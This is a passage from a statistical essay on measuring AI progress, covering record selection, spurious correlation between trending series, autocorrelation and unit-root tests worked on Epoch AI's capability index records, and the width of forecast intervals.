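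Several models share a release date, so the count of records depends on how the analyst orders them. Two same-day pairs in the table could raise the count to 18 or 19. Measurement error creates some false records and hides some real ones, but independent errors around a rising trend pull the count down towards 5.6, so they are unlikely to explain the excess.

### Repeating the best score every day

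Some analysts turn a record series into a daily one by carrying the best score forward until a new model beats it. GPT-4 held the ECI record from 14 March 2023 to 29 February 2024, so a daily series would contain its score 352 times and omit the more than 30 other models in the dataset that fell short of it in that period. Over the whole period covered by the data, 17 records would become 1,442 daily values. If the residuals stayed about the same size, the naive standard error would shrink by a factor of about nine, although the series contains no new measurements. Switching from yearly to monthly totals has a similar effect, except that here most of the added points are exact copies.

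A carry-forward series can also make a faster release schedule look like faster progress. Suppose a laboratory's technology improves by a steady 12 points a year, and it releases its best model every January. One January's model scores 100 and remains the best available all year. The laboratory then switches to quarterly releases, which score 112, 115, 118 and 121 over the next year. The best available score, averaged over each day of the year, rises by 16.5 points, from 100 to 116.5, and then by 12 the year after. The public got better models sooner, but the technology did not improve any faster. An analyst whose data ended soon after the switch could easily report an acceleration.

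Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each of its four capability measures in four ways, partly to guard against this problem.

| Version | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all previous releases | Keeps lucky scores and drops low ones |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Depends on which companies and models count |
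| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated every day | Copies points and responds to the release schedule |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line between successive records, read off every day | Creates points from scores that came later |

Interpolation fixes the problem in the example above, because straight lines between the releases rise by exactly 12 points a year. But the interpolated value for any day between two records depends on the second record, which nobody had seen by that day. This makes an interpolated series awkward for testing forecasts.

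Epoch AI reports that its main conclusions, including a recent speed-up on three of the four measures, held in all four versions. But three of the versions use the same record-setters, so their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how the points are spaced or weighted. Only the named releases can include a model that scored below its predecessors, so they are the most informative check on selection. They still involve some hindsight if the analysts chose the three companies because those companies turned out to lead the field.

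For the daily versions, Epoch AI tested how stable its ranking of curves was by removing continuous blocks of 10% of the points. This is sensible, since removing one day from a run of identical values would change almost nothing.

### Records and the alternatives

Forecasters often want to know what the best available AI system will be able to do, and records track this directly. A government preparing for AI misuse has to consider the strongest model someone could use, and the release of a small, cheap model doesn't make the strongest one any weaker. A trend line fitted to every release would mix progress at the frontier with changes in how many small models companies publish. Selection bias is also small compared with the growth in many series. The ECI record rose by 50 points over the four years of Epoch AI's dataset, far more than a plausible winner's curse could add.

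The close fit of a record series does not measure how precisely its slope is known. One remedy is to identify the record-holders using half of a benchmark's tasks and plot their scores on the other half, much as Xu and colleagues did to check their correction. Luck in the first half then no longer inflates the plotted scores, although each score is based on fewer tasks.

Another option is to fit a line to every flagship model from a fixed list of developers, including the disappointing ones. The residuals then show how much flagships vary. But the line describes a typical flagship, so a forecast for the best model has to add the usual gap between the best model and a typical flagship. This method also needs a rule, ideally set in advance, for which models count as flagships.

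Quantile regression uses all the models but fits a line near the top of the range. A 98% line is fitted so that about 98% of models fall below it. The fit penalizes each point by 0.98 times its distance above the line or 0.02 times its distance below, so many models end up below the line and few above it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this method on thousands of models to estimate what score a given amount of training compute can achieve. They preferred it to fitting the maximum because the expected maximum rises with the number of models even if nothing else changes, whereas the true 98th percentile does not.

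A single odd result can also distort a maximum. In their data, one model derived from Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best from the same base scored 36%. They also checked their method by fitting curves to one period and counting how many models from the next fell below them. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many newer models scored above the curve, which suggests that scores had improved for a given amount of compute.

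This approach needs a lot of data. Epoch AI's 149 models average about 37 a year, so a 98% line would depend on very few of them and have much of the same instability as the records. A 90% line would be steadier but further from the frontier. Either line would also shift if developers published more small models. The errors of neighbouring models can still be correlated, so the standard errors need the same care as those of an ordinary trend line.

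It is also possible to model the maximum directly and include the number of models released. With Gumbel-distributed scores, the best of n has the same distribution as a single score, shifted up by s·ln(n), where s is the scale of the distribution. The expected best score in each period is then

a + b·t + s·ln(n)

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, s is about 3.9, and doubling the number of models raises the expected best score by 2.7 points. If scores vary because the models differ in quality, releasing more models produces a better best model, but if they vary because of measurement error, only the reported score goes up. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of the error. If the number of releases grows steadily over time, its effect is also hard to separate from the trend b in a short series.

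## Simulation experiments on series whose true trend is known

The true trend behind real data is unknown, so nobody can check how often a confidence interval contains it. In a simulation, a researcher generates many artificial series by a known rule, applies the usual method to each and counts the wrong answers. The false-positive rate is the share of runs in which a test finds a relationship that doesn't exist, and it should be about 5% for a test at the 5% level. Coverage is the share of runs in which a confidence interval contains the true slope, and it should be about 95% for a 95% interval. When the series are autocorrelated, the usual methods can produce rates far from both of these values.

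### Correlations between unrelated series

The proportion of marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate both fell from 1866 to 1911. *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the two. By the ordinary test, the odds against getting this by chance are many millions to one, but Yule considered the correlation "sheer nonsense". The test treats the 46 years as independent draws, but each year's figures were close to the previous year's.

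To find out how such correlations arise, Yule compared pairs of unrelated artificial series, each ten values long. For his main set of random walks, he drew numbered counters from a bag and kept a running total. He also built running totals with correlated steps, where each step was the sum of eleven random numbers, ten of them shared with the next step. He calculated 600 correlations for each kind of series. The percentages and the last standard deviation below are derived from his frequency tables.

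| Type of series | Standard deviation of the correlations | Correlations beyond ±0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.32 | 0.7% |
| Random walk with independent steps | 0.51 | 12% |
| Running total with correlated steps | 0.79 | 58% |

The true correlation is zero in every row. Yule explained that a series with correlated steps tends to keep rising or falling for a while, so any two such series will seem to move together or in opposite directions over a short period. A running total of chip sales has correlated steps if strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters.

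Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, did the same for regression, which fits a line that predicts one series from another. They generated pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and tested whether the slope differed from zero. The test statistic is the slope divided by its naive standard error, and values above about 2 normally count as significant. Its average size over 100 runs was 4.5 instead of the expected 0.8, and about three-quarters of the runs gave a false positive. They calculated that the threshold should be 11.2 instead of 2. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the false-positive rate reached 96%.

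They also tried random walks with independent noise added to each value, which may be closer to an AI capability score with measurement error. The false-positive rate with one predictor was still 64%.

Longer series make false positives more common. The econometrician Peter Phillips explained why in 1986. As two unrelated random walks get longer, they wander further, and the estimated slope between them does not converge to zero. But the naive standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the test statistic grows in proportion to √n. An average test statistic of 4.5 with 50 points implies about 9 with 200 points and 28 with 2,000. In *Spurious correlations and random walks*, a simulation from 2019, the false-positive rate rises from 71% with 50 points to 97% with 2,000, while the typical strength of the correlation stays near 0.4.

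### Fitting a line to a random walk

Random walks also cause trouble for trend lines, which are regressions on time. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted lines to random walks without drift. R-squared was around 0.44 regardless of the series' length, and the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. The residuals had only about 14% of the original series' variation around its starting point. This is consistent with the R-squared, which is based on variation around the average. The fitting also created apparent cycles in the residuals.

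Many AI charts have an R-squared far above 0.44, but a random walk with only modest drift can match them. If a random walk's average growth per period equals the size of a typical shock, a line fitted to 20 periods has an R-squared of about 0.96. A trend-stationary series with the same growth and shocks has an R-squared of about 0.97, so R-squared is of little use for distinguishing the two.

The fitted slope is still a fairly good estimate of a random walk's drift. Its true variance is only about a fifth larger than that of the average step, which is the best estimate. But the naive standard error is too small by a factor of roughly √(1.5n), where n is the number of points, so a 95% interval based on it contains the true drift in only about a third of random walks with 16 points and about an eighth of those with 100.

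Coverage is better for fast-growing running totals. When quarterly totals grow 3.3 times a year, the estimated standard error is too small by a factor of 2.6, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true trend about 55% of the time.

*Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) showed mathematically that standard F tests do not adequately distinguish a trend from a random walk. These tests check whether a trend improves the fit by more than chance would. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures autocorrelation in the residuals, was more useful.

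These results may exaggerate the danger for a careful analyst. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, points out that spurious regressions usually leave obvious autocorrelation in the residuals, and that a conscientious researcher would notice it and refit the line with a correction. With that correction, false-positive rates in his simulations of several typical cases were very close to their intended values.

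His argument concerns regressions of one series on another, and corrections seem to work less well for trend lines. The Cochrane–Orcutt correction, a standard method, estimates the correlation r between neighbouring residuals, subtracts r times the previous value from each value, and refits the line. Nelson and Kang found that it only partly removed the bias towards finding a trend. The estimate of r tends to be too low, especially in short series, because the first line already fits much of the random wandering. For the invented random walk that began 10, 24, 33, the residuals have a correlation of −0.45, when r should be 1. A correction based on −0.45 would make the error bars even narrower.

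### Predicting one AI measure from another

Capability scores and time horizons both rise over time, so they would correlate even if they had little else in common. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

where C is a model's score on their original scale. GPT-5 has a score of 2.65, so the formula gives it a horizon of about 3 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes.

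They fitted the line to a random 60% of the models and checked it on the other 40%, where R-squared was 0.85. Most single benchmarks did worse. Twenty of the 38 had too few models in common with METR's data to test, and the other 18 had a median R-squared of 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had an R-squared of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, meaning its predictions for the held-out models were worse than guessing their average, even though it and METR's tasks are both mainly about software.

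Ho and colleagues discounted the R-squared of 0.97 for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, because it came from only about ten models. Yule's experiments support their caution. An R-squared of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of 0.985, and about one in ten of his unrelated pairs of ten-value series with correlated steps had a correlation beyond ±0.98.

A simple formula shows how much of a fit a shared trend could produce. Suppose capability and log time horizon each follow a straight line over time, with unrelated errors. The R-squared between them is then the product of two others:

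R²(capability, horizon) = R²(capability, date) × R²(horizon, date)

Release dates account for about 82% of the variation in the scores that Ho and colleagues list for 17 well-known models. If release dates also account for 90% of the variation in log time horizons, the shared trend alone would give an R-squared of 0.82 × 0.90, or 0.74. Most of the reported 0.85 could therefore come from both measures rising over time.

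The partial correlation measures how closely the two are related once the effect of date has been removed from both. If x is capability, y is log time horizon and t is date, it equals

(r_xy − r_xt·r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)·(1 − r_yt²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation. With the figures above it is 0.47. Capability would then explain about 22% of the variation in time horizons that release dates leave unexplained. If dates accounted for 80% of the variation in horizons instead of 90%, that share would be 35%. These numbers are rough, since the 17 listed models are not exactly the ones in the fit, but they show how far an R-squared of 0.85 can fall once date is taken into account.

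Holding out a random 40% of the models protects against a line that fits only the models used to draw it, but not against a shared trend. The held-out models came from the same period as the others, so two unrelated measures that both rose steadily over that period would pass the same test. Splitting the models by date would be a harder test, because a line fitted to earlier models would have to predict later ones, but two unrelated trends could still pass if both continued. A more direct test would be to predict the held-out horizons from release dates alone and measure how much the capability scores improve on those predictions.

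The check also used few models. About 26 had both a capability score and a time horizon, so the held-out group contained about ten. Even if those ten were independent, a sample R-squared of 0.85 would be consistent with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.96.

### When two measures share a flaw

Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is less convincing because the two measures share some weaknesses. Both use S-shaped curves to turn success rates into a position on a scale, and both depend on a mixture of older, easier tests and newer, harder ones. A change in the kind of test could bend both trends at about the same time.

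METR's shortest tasks take people a few seconds and involve a single step, while its long ones require many. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task 12% of the time, and one that completes each step 95% of the time will finish it 36% of the time. The same improvement on a one-step task would raise the success rate by only 5 percentage points. Steady improvement in reliability could therefore look like faster progress as models move from short tasks to long ones. Nguyen and Fithian also find that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones, which is further evidence that equal distances on METR's scale need not represent equal gains in ability.

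Benchmark indices may have a similar problem. More than half of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used date from 2024 or 2025, when reasoning models appeared. If the newer tests mostly measure multi-step reasoning, they shift the general score towards what those models do best. Both the capability index and the time horizon seem to speed up in 2024. A real acceleration would explain this, but so would a change in the tests behind both measures. If the tests changed, the agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

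The size of this effect is unclear. When Ho and colleagues refitted their index with 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But random selections usually contain a similar mixture of old and new benchmarks, so they are a weak check on a flaw that most of the new benchmarks share.

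Another check was whether laboratories had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks for which a major laboratory had published its own results than on other benchmarks. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

### Removing the shared trend

**Correlating changes.** An analyst can compare the period-to-period changes in two rising series instead of their levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the false-positive rate fell to between 2% and 10%. It was 7% to 13% when the series contained added noise. They also cite a 1971 regression of British consumer spending on the money stock and another type of spending, using data for 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R-squared, which penalizes extra predictors, was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes.

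Changes between AI models are noisy. If each score has an independent measurement error, the difference between two scores has twice the error variance of one, while the true improvement from one model to the next may be small. Changes in two series can therefore be weakly correlated even when the series are really related. Ten models give only nine changes, and a correlation between nine independent pairs has to exceed 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. Granger and Newbold suggested building models of both levels and changes and interpreting the results together, rather than recommending differencing for every problem.

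Another option is to fit a line over time to each series and correlate the residuals. This works well if the series are trend-stationary and their errors fade quickly. Nelson and Kang found that it fails for random walks, because unrelated pairs still correlate after detrending. Box and Newbold's *Comments on a Paper of Coen et al* illustrates the risk by plotting correlations between detrended British car production and a detrended share index beside those for two unrelated detrended random walks.

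Autocorrelation remains a problem even if the errors do fade. Granger and Newbold quote a formula for two unrelated series of n values in which neighbouring values have a correlation of r:

expected R² = (1/n)·(1 + r²)/(1 − r²)

With 20 values and r = 0.9, the expected R-squared is 0.47. Sixteen quarterly totals that grow 3.3-fold a year have r = 0.74 around their trend, so the expected R-squared is 0.21, compared with 0.06 for independent errors.

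Detrending also cannot remove a flaw that both measures share. If a change in the tests makes both measures bend upwards in 2024, subtracting a straight line from each leaves the same V-shaped pattern in the residuals. The residuals will then correlate, which will look like independent support.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 came out three days apart in February 2025, so general progress over time cannot explain a difference between them. Their capability scores are 2.22 and 2.09, from which the formula of Ho and colleagues predicts horizons of 37 and 23 minutes. If the measured horizons of many such pairs were in the predicted order, with gaps of about the right size, this would be good evidence that capability scores help predict horizons even when the release date is known. But there are few such pairs, and the gaps are often smaller than the errors in METR's estimates. Specialisation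 also matters more in these comparisons. Ho and colleagues found that their index underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding results and overpredicted those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

**Testing for cointegration.** Two series are cointegrated if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them does not. For example, the prices of gold in London and New York can each drift anywhere, but the gap between them stays small because traders buy where gold is cheap and sell where it is expensive. In symbols, x and y both have unit roots, but y − βx returns to a stable level for some β. A regression between cointegrated series is not spurious, and more data improves the estimate of β.

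If time horizons and capability scores were cointegrated, a model with an unusually long horizon for its score would be a temporary exception, and later models would return to the usual relation. The standard Engle–Granger test regresses one series on the other and tests the residuals for a unit root. It needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary unit-root test because least squares fits the line that keeps the residuals small. With a couple of dozen irregularly spaced models, the test would have little chance of finding cointegration even if it existed. Even if the result were positive, the two measures could be moving together because the tests behind them share the same flaws.

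### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues' work on algorithmic progress shows how much uncertainty a shared trend can hide. Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They modelled capability as

C = k·log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of additional compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same capability.

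Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line through all the models attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. This makes k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. For their main estimate, they calculated k only within families of models that share the same algorithms and training data but differ in size. Date cannot affect the slope within a family, but they had only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each.

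The rise in b was estimated in two ways, from the models with the highest capability at each point in time and from the models with the best algorithms for their compute.

| How they estimated k | Algorithmic progress per year, most capable models | Algorithmic progress per year, best algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |
| Within families | 6× (1 to 50) | 9× (3 to 40) |

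Within families, the central estimates are more than twice as high and the ranges are much wider. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 3 to 40 is about four times as wide as that from 2.6 to 4.8. The comparison isn't exact, because the family ranges cover the confidence intervals of three families, while each range in the first row is a single interval. Most of the spread comes from k, which was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. Since k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest difference has a large effect. The estimates for the most capable models in the three families are 5, 4 and 20 times a year, respectively. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

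Regressing on compute and release date together, which is mathematically the same as detrending both capability and compute before comparing them, gave 20 times a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. That interval doesn't overlap with the 2.6 to 4.8 from the pooled slope, although both come from the same collection of models. The two methods estimate slightly different things, but the gap also suggests that neither interval includes the uncertainty about how to separate compute from time.

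Compute and date rise together, so the data contain few cases where one changes without the other. If date explains a share R² of the variation in log compute, including it multiplies the variance of the estimate of k by 1/(1 − R²), for the same residual scatter. At an R² of 0.8, the standard error of k is 2.2 times as large. Autocorrelated errors would increase it further.

All of these central estimates are above 1, which indicates that algorithms have improved. The estimated speeds of improvement differ by a factor of about seven, and the lowest family range includes no improvement.

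As a rough check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute, which avoids estimating k. Their results for ten capability bands ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. Comparisons over short periods can be especially misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a month of algorithmic progress would imply an improvement of about 244 million times (5¹²) in a year.

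## Tests for autocorrelation and nonstationarity, worked on a published AI series

With real data, an analyst has to judge from the series whether the errors are independent and whether shocks fade. Each standard test starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the analyst rejects only if the data would be unusual if it were true, usually at the 5% level. With few observations, a test often fails to reject a false null hypothesis.

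Epoch AI fits a line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models. This series is a useful example because, like most AI series, it is short and irregularly spaced. The table lists the 13 models and their scores as of 1 September 2026. Its last column compares each rise in the record with the rise expected from average growth over the same number of days. Epoch AI published the scores and the line, while the tests and alternative statistical models below were newly calculated from its data.

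| Model | Released | Days since last record | ECI | Residual | Rise minus expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | – | 136.64 | −0.7 | – |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 104 | 144.63 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 147.06 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 55 | 147.51 | −0.3 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 58 | 150.00 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
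| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 61 | 150.29 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 42 | 153.06 | −1.0 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 155.07 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 156.22 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 158.55 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 161.71 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 47 | 162.48 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

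Least squares gives a slope of 14.2 points a year with an R-squared of 0.98. The naive standard error is 0.63, so the 95% interval runs from 12.8 to 15.6.

### Are the residuals correlated?

The simplest check is to plot the residuals in date order and look for long runs on one side of zero. Here the residuals form eight runs, close to the average of about 7.5 expected if the errors were independent. The longest run is four models below the line, from o3-pro to Gemini 3 Pro. A plot can also show a bend or a single odd point that most formal tests can miss because they reduce the residuals to one number. But people easily see patterns in a dozen random points, so a plot needs a numerical check.

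The lag-one autocorrelation, r₁, measures how closely each residual follows the one before it:

r₁ = Σ e(t)·e(t − 1) / Σ e(t)²

A textbook chapter, *Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models*, gives the usual rule that an autocorrelation is significant if it is further from zero than 2/√T, where T is the number of observations. In the chapter's example, 51 monthly values of an index of inflation-linked bonds have an autocorrelation of 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.28. The ECI residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.03, which is not significant because the threshold for 13 models is 0.55.

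The Durbin–Watson test compares the differences between neighbouring residuals with the residuals themselves:

d = Σ (e(t) − e(t − 1))² / Σ e(t)²

The statistic is near 2 under the null hypothesis of no correlation between neighbouring errors, and it falls towards 0 as positive correlation increases. The exact threshold depends on the dates of the observations, so the standard tables give a lower and an upper bound. For a line through 13 points, a result below 1.01 is significant evidence of positive autocorrelation, a result above 1.34 is not, and anything between is inconclusive. The ECI line gives 1.90.

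Durbin–Watson covers only neighbouring errors. The Ljung–Box test combines autocorrelations at several lags, with the null hypothesis that all of them are zero:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k)

Here r_k is the correlation between residuals k models apart, and the sum runs over the chosen lags. With three lags, Q is 1.3 for the ECI line, below the threshold of 7.8. The Breusch–Godfrey test has a similar null hypothesis but uses a second regression, which predicts each residual from the date and earlier residuals. The test statistic is that regression's R-squared times the number of points. The test also works when the original regression includes past values of the series, where Durbin–Watson is unreliable. With one lag, the statistic is 0.01 for the ECI line, below the threshold of 3.8.

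None of these tests finds autocorrelation, but they would probably miss a moderate amount. Fitting a line removes some of the slow wandering that the tests are meant to detect, so r₁ would average about −0.15 for these release dates even if the errors were independent. A true correlation of 0.5 between 13 evenly spaced errors would produce an average r₁ of only about 0.19, far below the threshold of 0.55. With 30 points, the average would be about 0.37, roughly equal to the threshold, so the rule would still miss the correlation about half the time. Durbin–Watson is better at detecting a random walk, which would give a value of about 1.0 over 13 evenly spaced points, but that is close enough to the thresholds that the test would miss some random walks too. Adding more lags to Ljung–Box or Breusch–Godfrey doesn't help much, because the extra correlations come from even fewer pairs and the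 threshold rises.

Irregular dates weaken the tests further. All of them treat consecutive models as equally far apart, although o3 came 16 days after the record before it and Gemini 2.5 Pro came 104 days after its predecessor. If half of an error faded every three months, the correlation between consecutive errors would be 0.89 across the short gap and 0.45 across the long one, but a lag-one correlation combines both into a single number.

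### Do shocks fade?

Unit-root tests check whether the series returns to its line. The standard Dickey–Fuller test for a series with a trend fits

y(t) − y(t − 1) = a + b·t + γ·y(t − 1) + error

The null hypothesis is a unit root, where γ is zero, the previous level has no influence on the next change, and shocks are permanent. If γ is negative, a high value tends to precede a smaller rise, so the series returns towards its trend. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error, but the usual thresholds don't apply because the statistic is negative on average under the null hypothesis. For a series this short, the 5% threshold is about −3.9.

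If the models are numbered from 1 to 13 and their dates ignored, the statistic is −5.8, which rejects a unit root. That rejection depends on o1-mini, without which the statistic is −2.8. The first two gaps in the series are about 100 days each and the later ones average 44, so numbering the models makes early progress look faster than it was. Applying the test to residuals from the line fitted against date avoids this distortion. The estimate of γ is then −0.97, meaning that nearly all of one model's deviation from the line is gone by the next. The statistic is −3.2, however, which does not reach the threshold for rejecting a unit root. That threshold assumes even spacing, so it is a rough guide here.

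So even an estimate that the series recovers almost completely from a shock isn't enough to reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test adds earlier changes to the regression to absorb autocorrelation, but this would use up more of the few observations.

The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four authors, reverses the null hypothesis. It assumes that the series is trend-stationary and looks for evidence against that. With S(t) as the running total of the residuals up to time t, the statistic is

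Σ S(t)² / (n²·λ²)

where λ² is the estimated long-run variance. If the errors wander, the running totals become large. The threshold for a series with a trend is 0.146 at the 5% level and 0.119 at the 10% level. The ECI residuals give 0.138 if the long-run variance includes no autocorrelation and 0.119 if it includes two lags. At the 5% level, KPSS therefore doesn't reject a stable trend line, and Dickey–Fuller, with the correct dates, doesn't reject a random walk. The choice of lags matters a good deal in a series this short, because each added covariance is itself a noisy estimate.

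A bend in the trend complicates both tests. The econometrician Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a series that fluctuates around a trend with one break can look as if it has a unit root. A single line fitted to such a series leaves long runs of residuals on one side, much as permanent shocks would. Earlier work had found unit roots in nearly all of 14 long-run series for the American economy. When Perron allowed for a break at the 1929 crash, he rejected the unit root in 11 of the 14. He assumed the break date was known in advance, and an unknown date requires stricter thresholds.

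Epoch AI's scores contain a similar bend. Epoch AI fits separate lines, which rise by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. A single line fitted to all 18 models that set an overall record, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, still has an R-squared of 0.94. Yet GPT-4 is 9.3 points above this line, and the next four record-setters are 3.5 to 4.2 points below it. This misfit is easy to see on a chart, but the Durbin–Watson statistic is 1.23, which is in the inconclusive range for 18 points.

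### Correcting the error bars

**Newey–West standard errors** leave the least-squares slope unchanged but replace its naive standard error with one based on an estimate of the long-run variance, which includes covariances between nearby residuals and gives less weight to longer lags. In a long series, this corrects for autocorrelation without requiring an exact model of it. For the ECI line with two lags, the corrected standard error is 0.52, smaller than the naive 0.63. This decrease doesn't show that the slope is known more precisely, because residuals from a fitted line are smaller than the true errors, and with a dozen observations their estimated covariances can easily be negative by chance.

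**Generalised least squares** assumes a pattern of correlation and uses it to re-estimate both the line and its standard error. It handles irregular dates well, since the correlation can depend on the number of days between models. In this series the estimated correlation is almost zero, so the result is almost the same as with ordinary least squares.

A more informative check is to assume some persistence and see how much the results change. If half of each error fades every three months, the estimated slope is 14.5 points a year and the 95% interval is 11.1 to 17.9, about two and a half times as wide as the naive one. The residuals fit independence better, but the series is too short to rule out this much persistence.

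**A block bootstrap** estimates the slope's uncertainty by resampling. The analyst draws runs of neighbouring residuals at random, adds them to the fitted line and refits the slope. Repeating this many times shows how much the slope varies when short-term correlations stay intact. Thirteen residuals contain only ten different runs of four, and each artificial series needs just over three of them. The resampling removes correlations that last longer than a run. Four consecutive models also span anywhere from 107 to 216 days, so the time covered by a run can vary by about a factor of two.

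Differencing is the right correction for a random walk, because the changes between successive scores are independent. If the time between scores varies, the model has to allow for that. When shocks arrive at a steady rate, the change over g years has mean μ·g and variance σ²·g, where μ is the drift per year and σ² is the variance added per year.

The best estimate of μ is the total rise divided by the total time. The ECI record rose by 25.84 points in 1.74 years, or 14.9 points a year. To estimate σ², the analyst squares each entry in the last column of the table, divides each square by the gap in years, adds up the results and divides the sum by 11. This gives s² = 21.2, so shocks over a year have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The standard error of the drift is √(s²/T), where T is now the length of the series in years. This is 3.5 points a year, and the 95% interval for growth is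 7.2 to 22.5 points a year.

This estimate is sensitive to two features of the data. The drift depends only on the first and last scores, so starting from o1 instead of o1-mini lowers it to 13.4. The 16-day step to o3 also accounts for 31% of s², even though it was only 1.8 points larger than expected, because the calculation divides by the length of the gap. A difference that small could be measurement error rather than evidence of large shocks.

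### Forecasting two years ahead

If the series is a random walk with drift, the variance of a forecast h years past the last point is

s²·(h + h²/T)

The first term, s²·h, comes from future shocks, which add s² to the variance each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of s²/T. Over h years that error is multiplied by h, so its variance is multiplied by h². The second term is larger than the first when the forecast horizon is longer than the series.

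In June 2028, two years after Claude Fable 5, the variance terms are 42 and 49. They add up to 91, so the standard deviation is 9.5 points. With so few steps, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard deviations either side, so the random walk's forecast is 192 ± 21. The straight line's forecast is 190 ± 5. The central forecasts are almost the same, but the random walk's interval is more than four times as wide. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the random walk's margin is about four doublings either way and the line's is one.

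The formula needs a reasonable estimate of s², and this one comes from 12 steps. The formula also assumes constant drift. Forecasters have used past technologies to study how well such intervals work in practice.

### Mixing permanent shocks and noise

The line and the random walk are both extreme cases. The line treats every deviation as temporary, and the random walk treats every deviation as permanent. A state-space model allows both by separating an unobserved true level from the measured score:

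level now = previous level + drift + permanent shock

score = level + temporary noise

The order of the steps helps distinguish the two kinds of error. If the trend is steady but one model scores 2 points too high, the rise to that model is 2 points too large and the next rise is 2 points too small. With equal gaps, noise around a line produces a correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring steps, while a random walk produces a correlation of about zero.

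In the ECI series, the differences in the last column change sign in 9 of 11 neighbouring pairs. Independent steps would change sign that often only about 3% to 5% of the time. After scaling for the length of each gap, the correlation between neighbouring differences is −0.52, close to what noise around a line would produce. But with 12 steps, the 2/√T rule requires a correlation beyond ±0.58, so this result isn't significant on its own. Keeping only record-setters also removes every fall in score, which changes the pattern of steps in ways neither model includes.

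The next table shows both extremes and two mixtures fitted to the same scores. The relative likelihood compares how probable the observed steps are under each model with how probable they are under the straight line.

| Permanent shocks over a year (standard deviation) | Temporary noise (standard deviation) | Points per year (95% interval) | ECI in June 2028 (95% interval) | Relative likelihood |
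|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 1.2 | 14.2 (12.8 to 15.6) | 190 ± 5 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 14.5 (11.8 to 17.2) | 191 ± 8 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 0.7 | 14.8 (9.7 to 19.9) | 192 ± 14 | 0.31 |
| 4.6 (random walk) | None | 14.9 (7.2 to 22.5) | 192 ± 21 | 0.05 |

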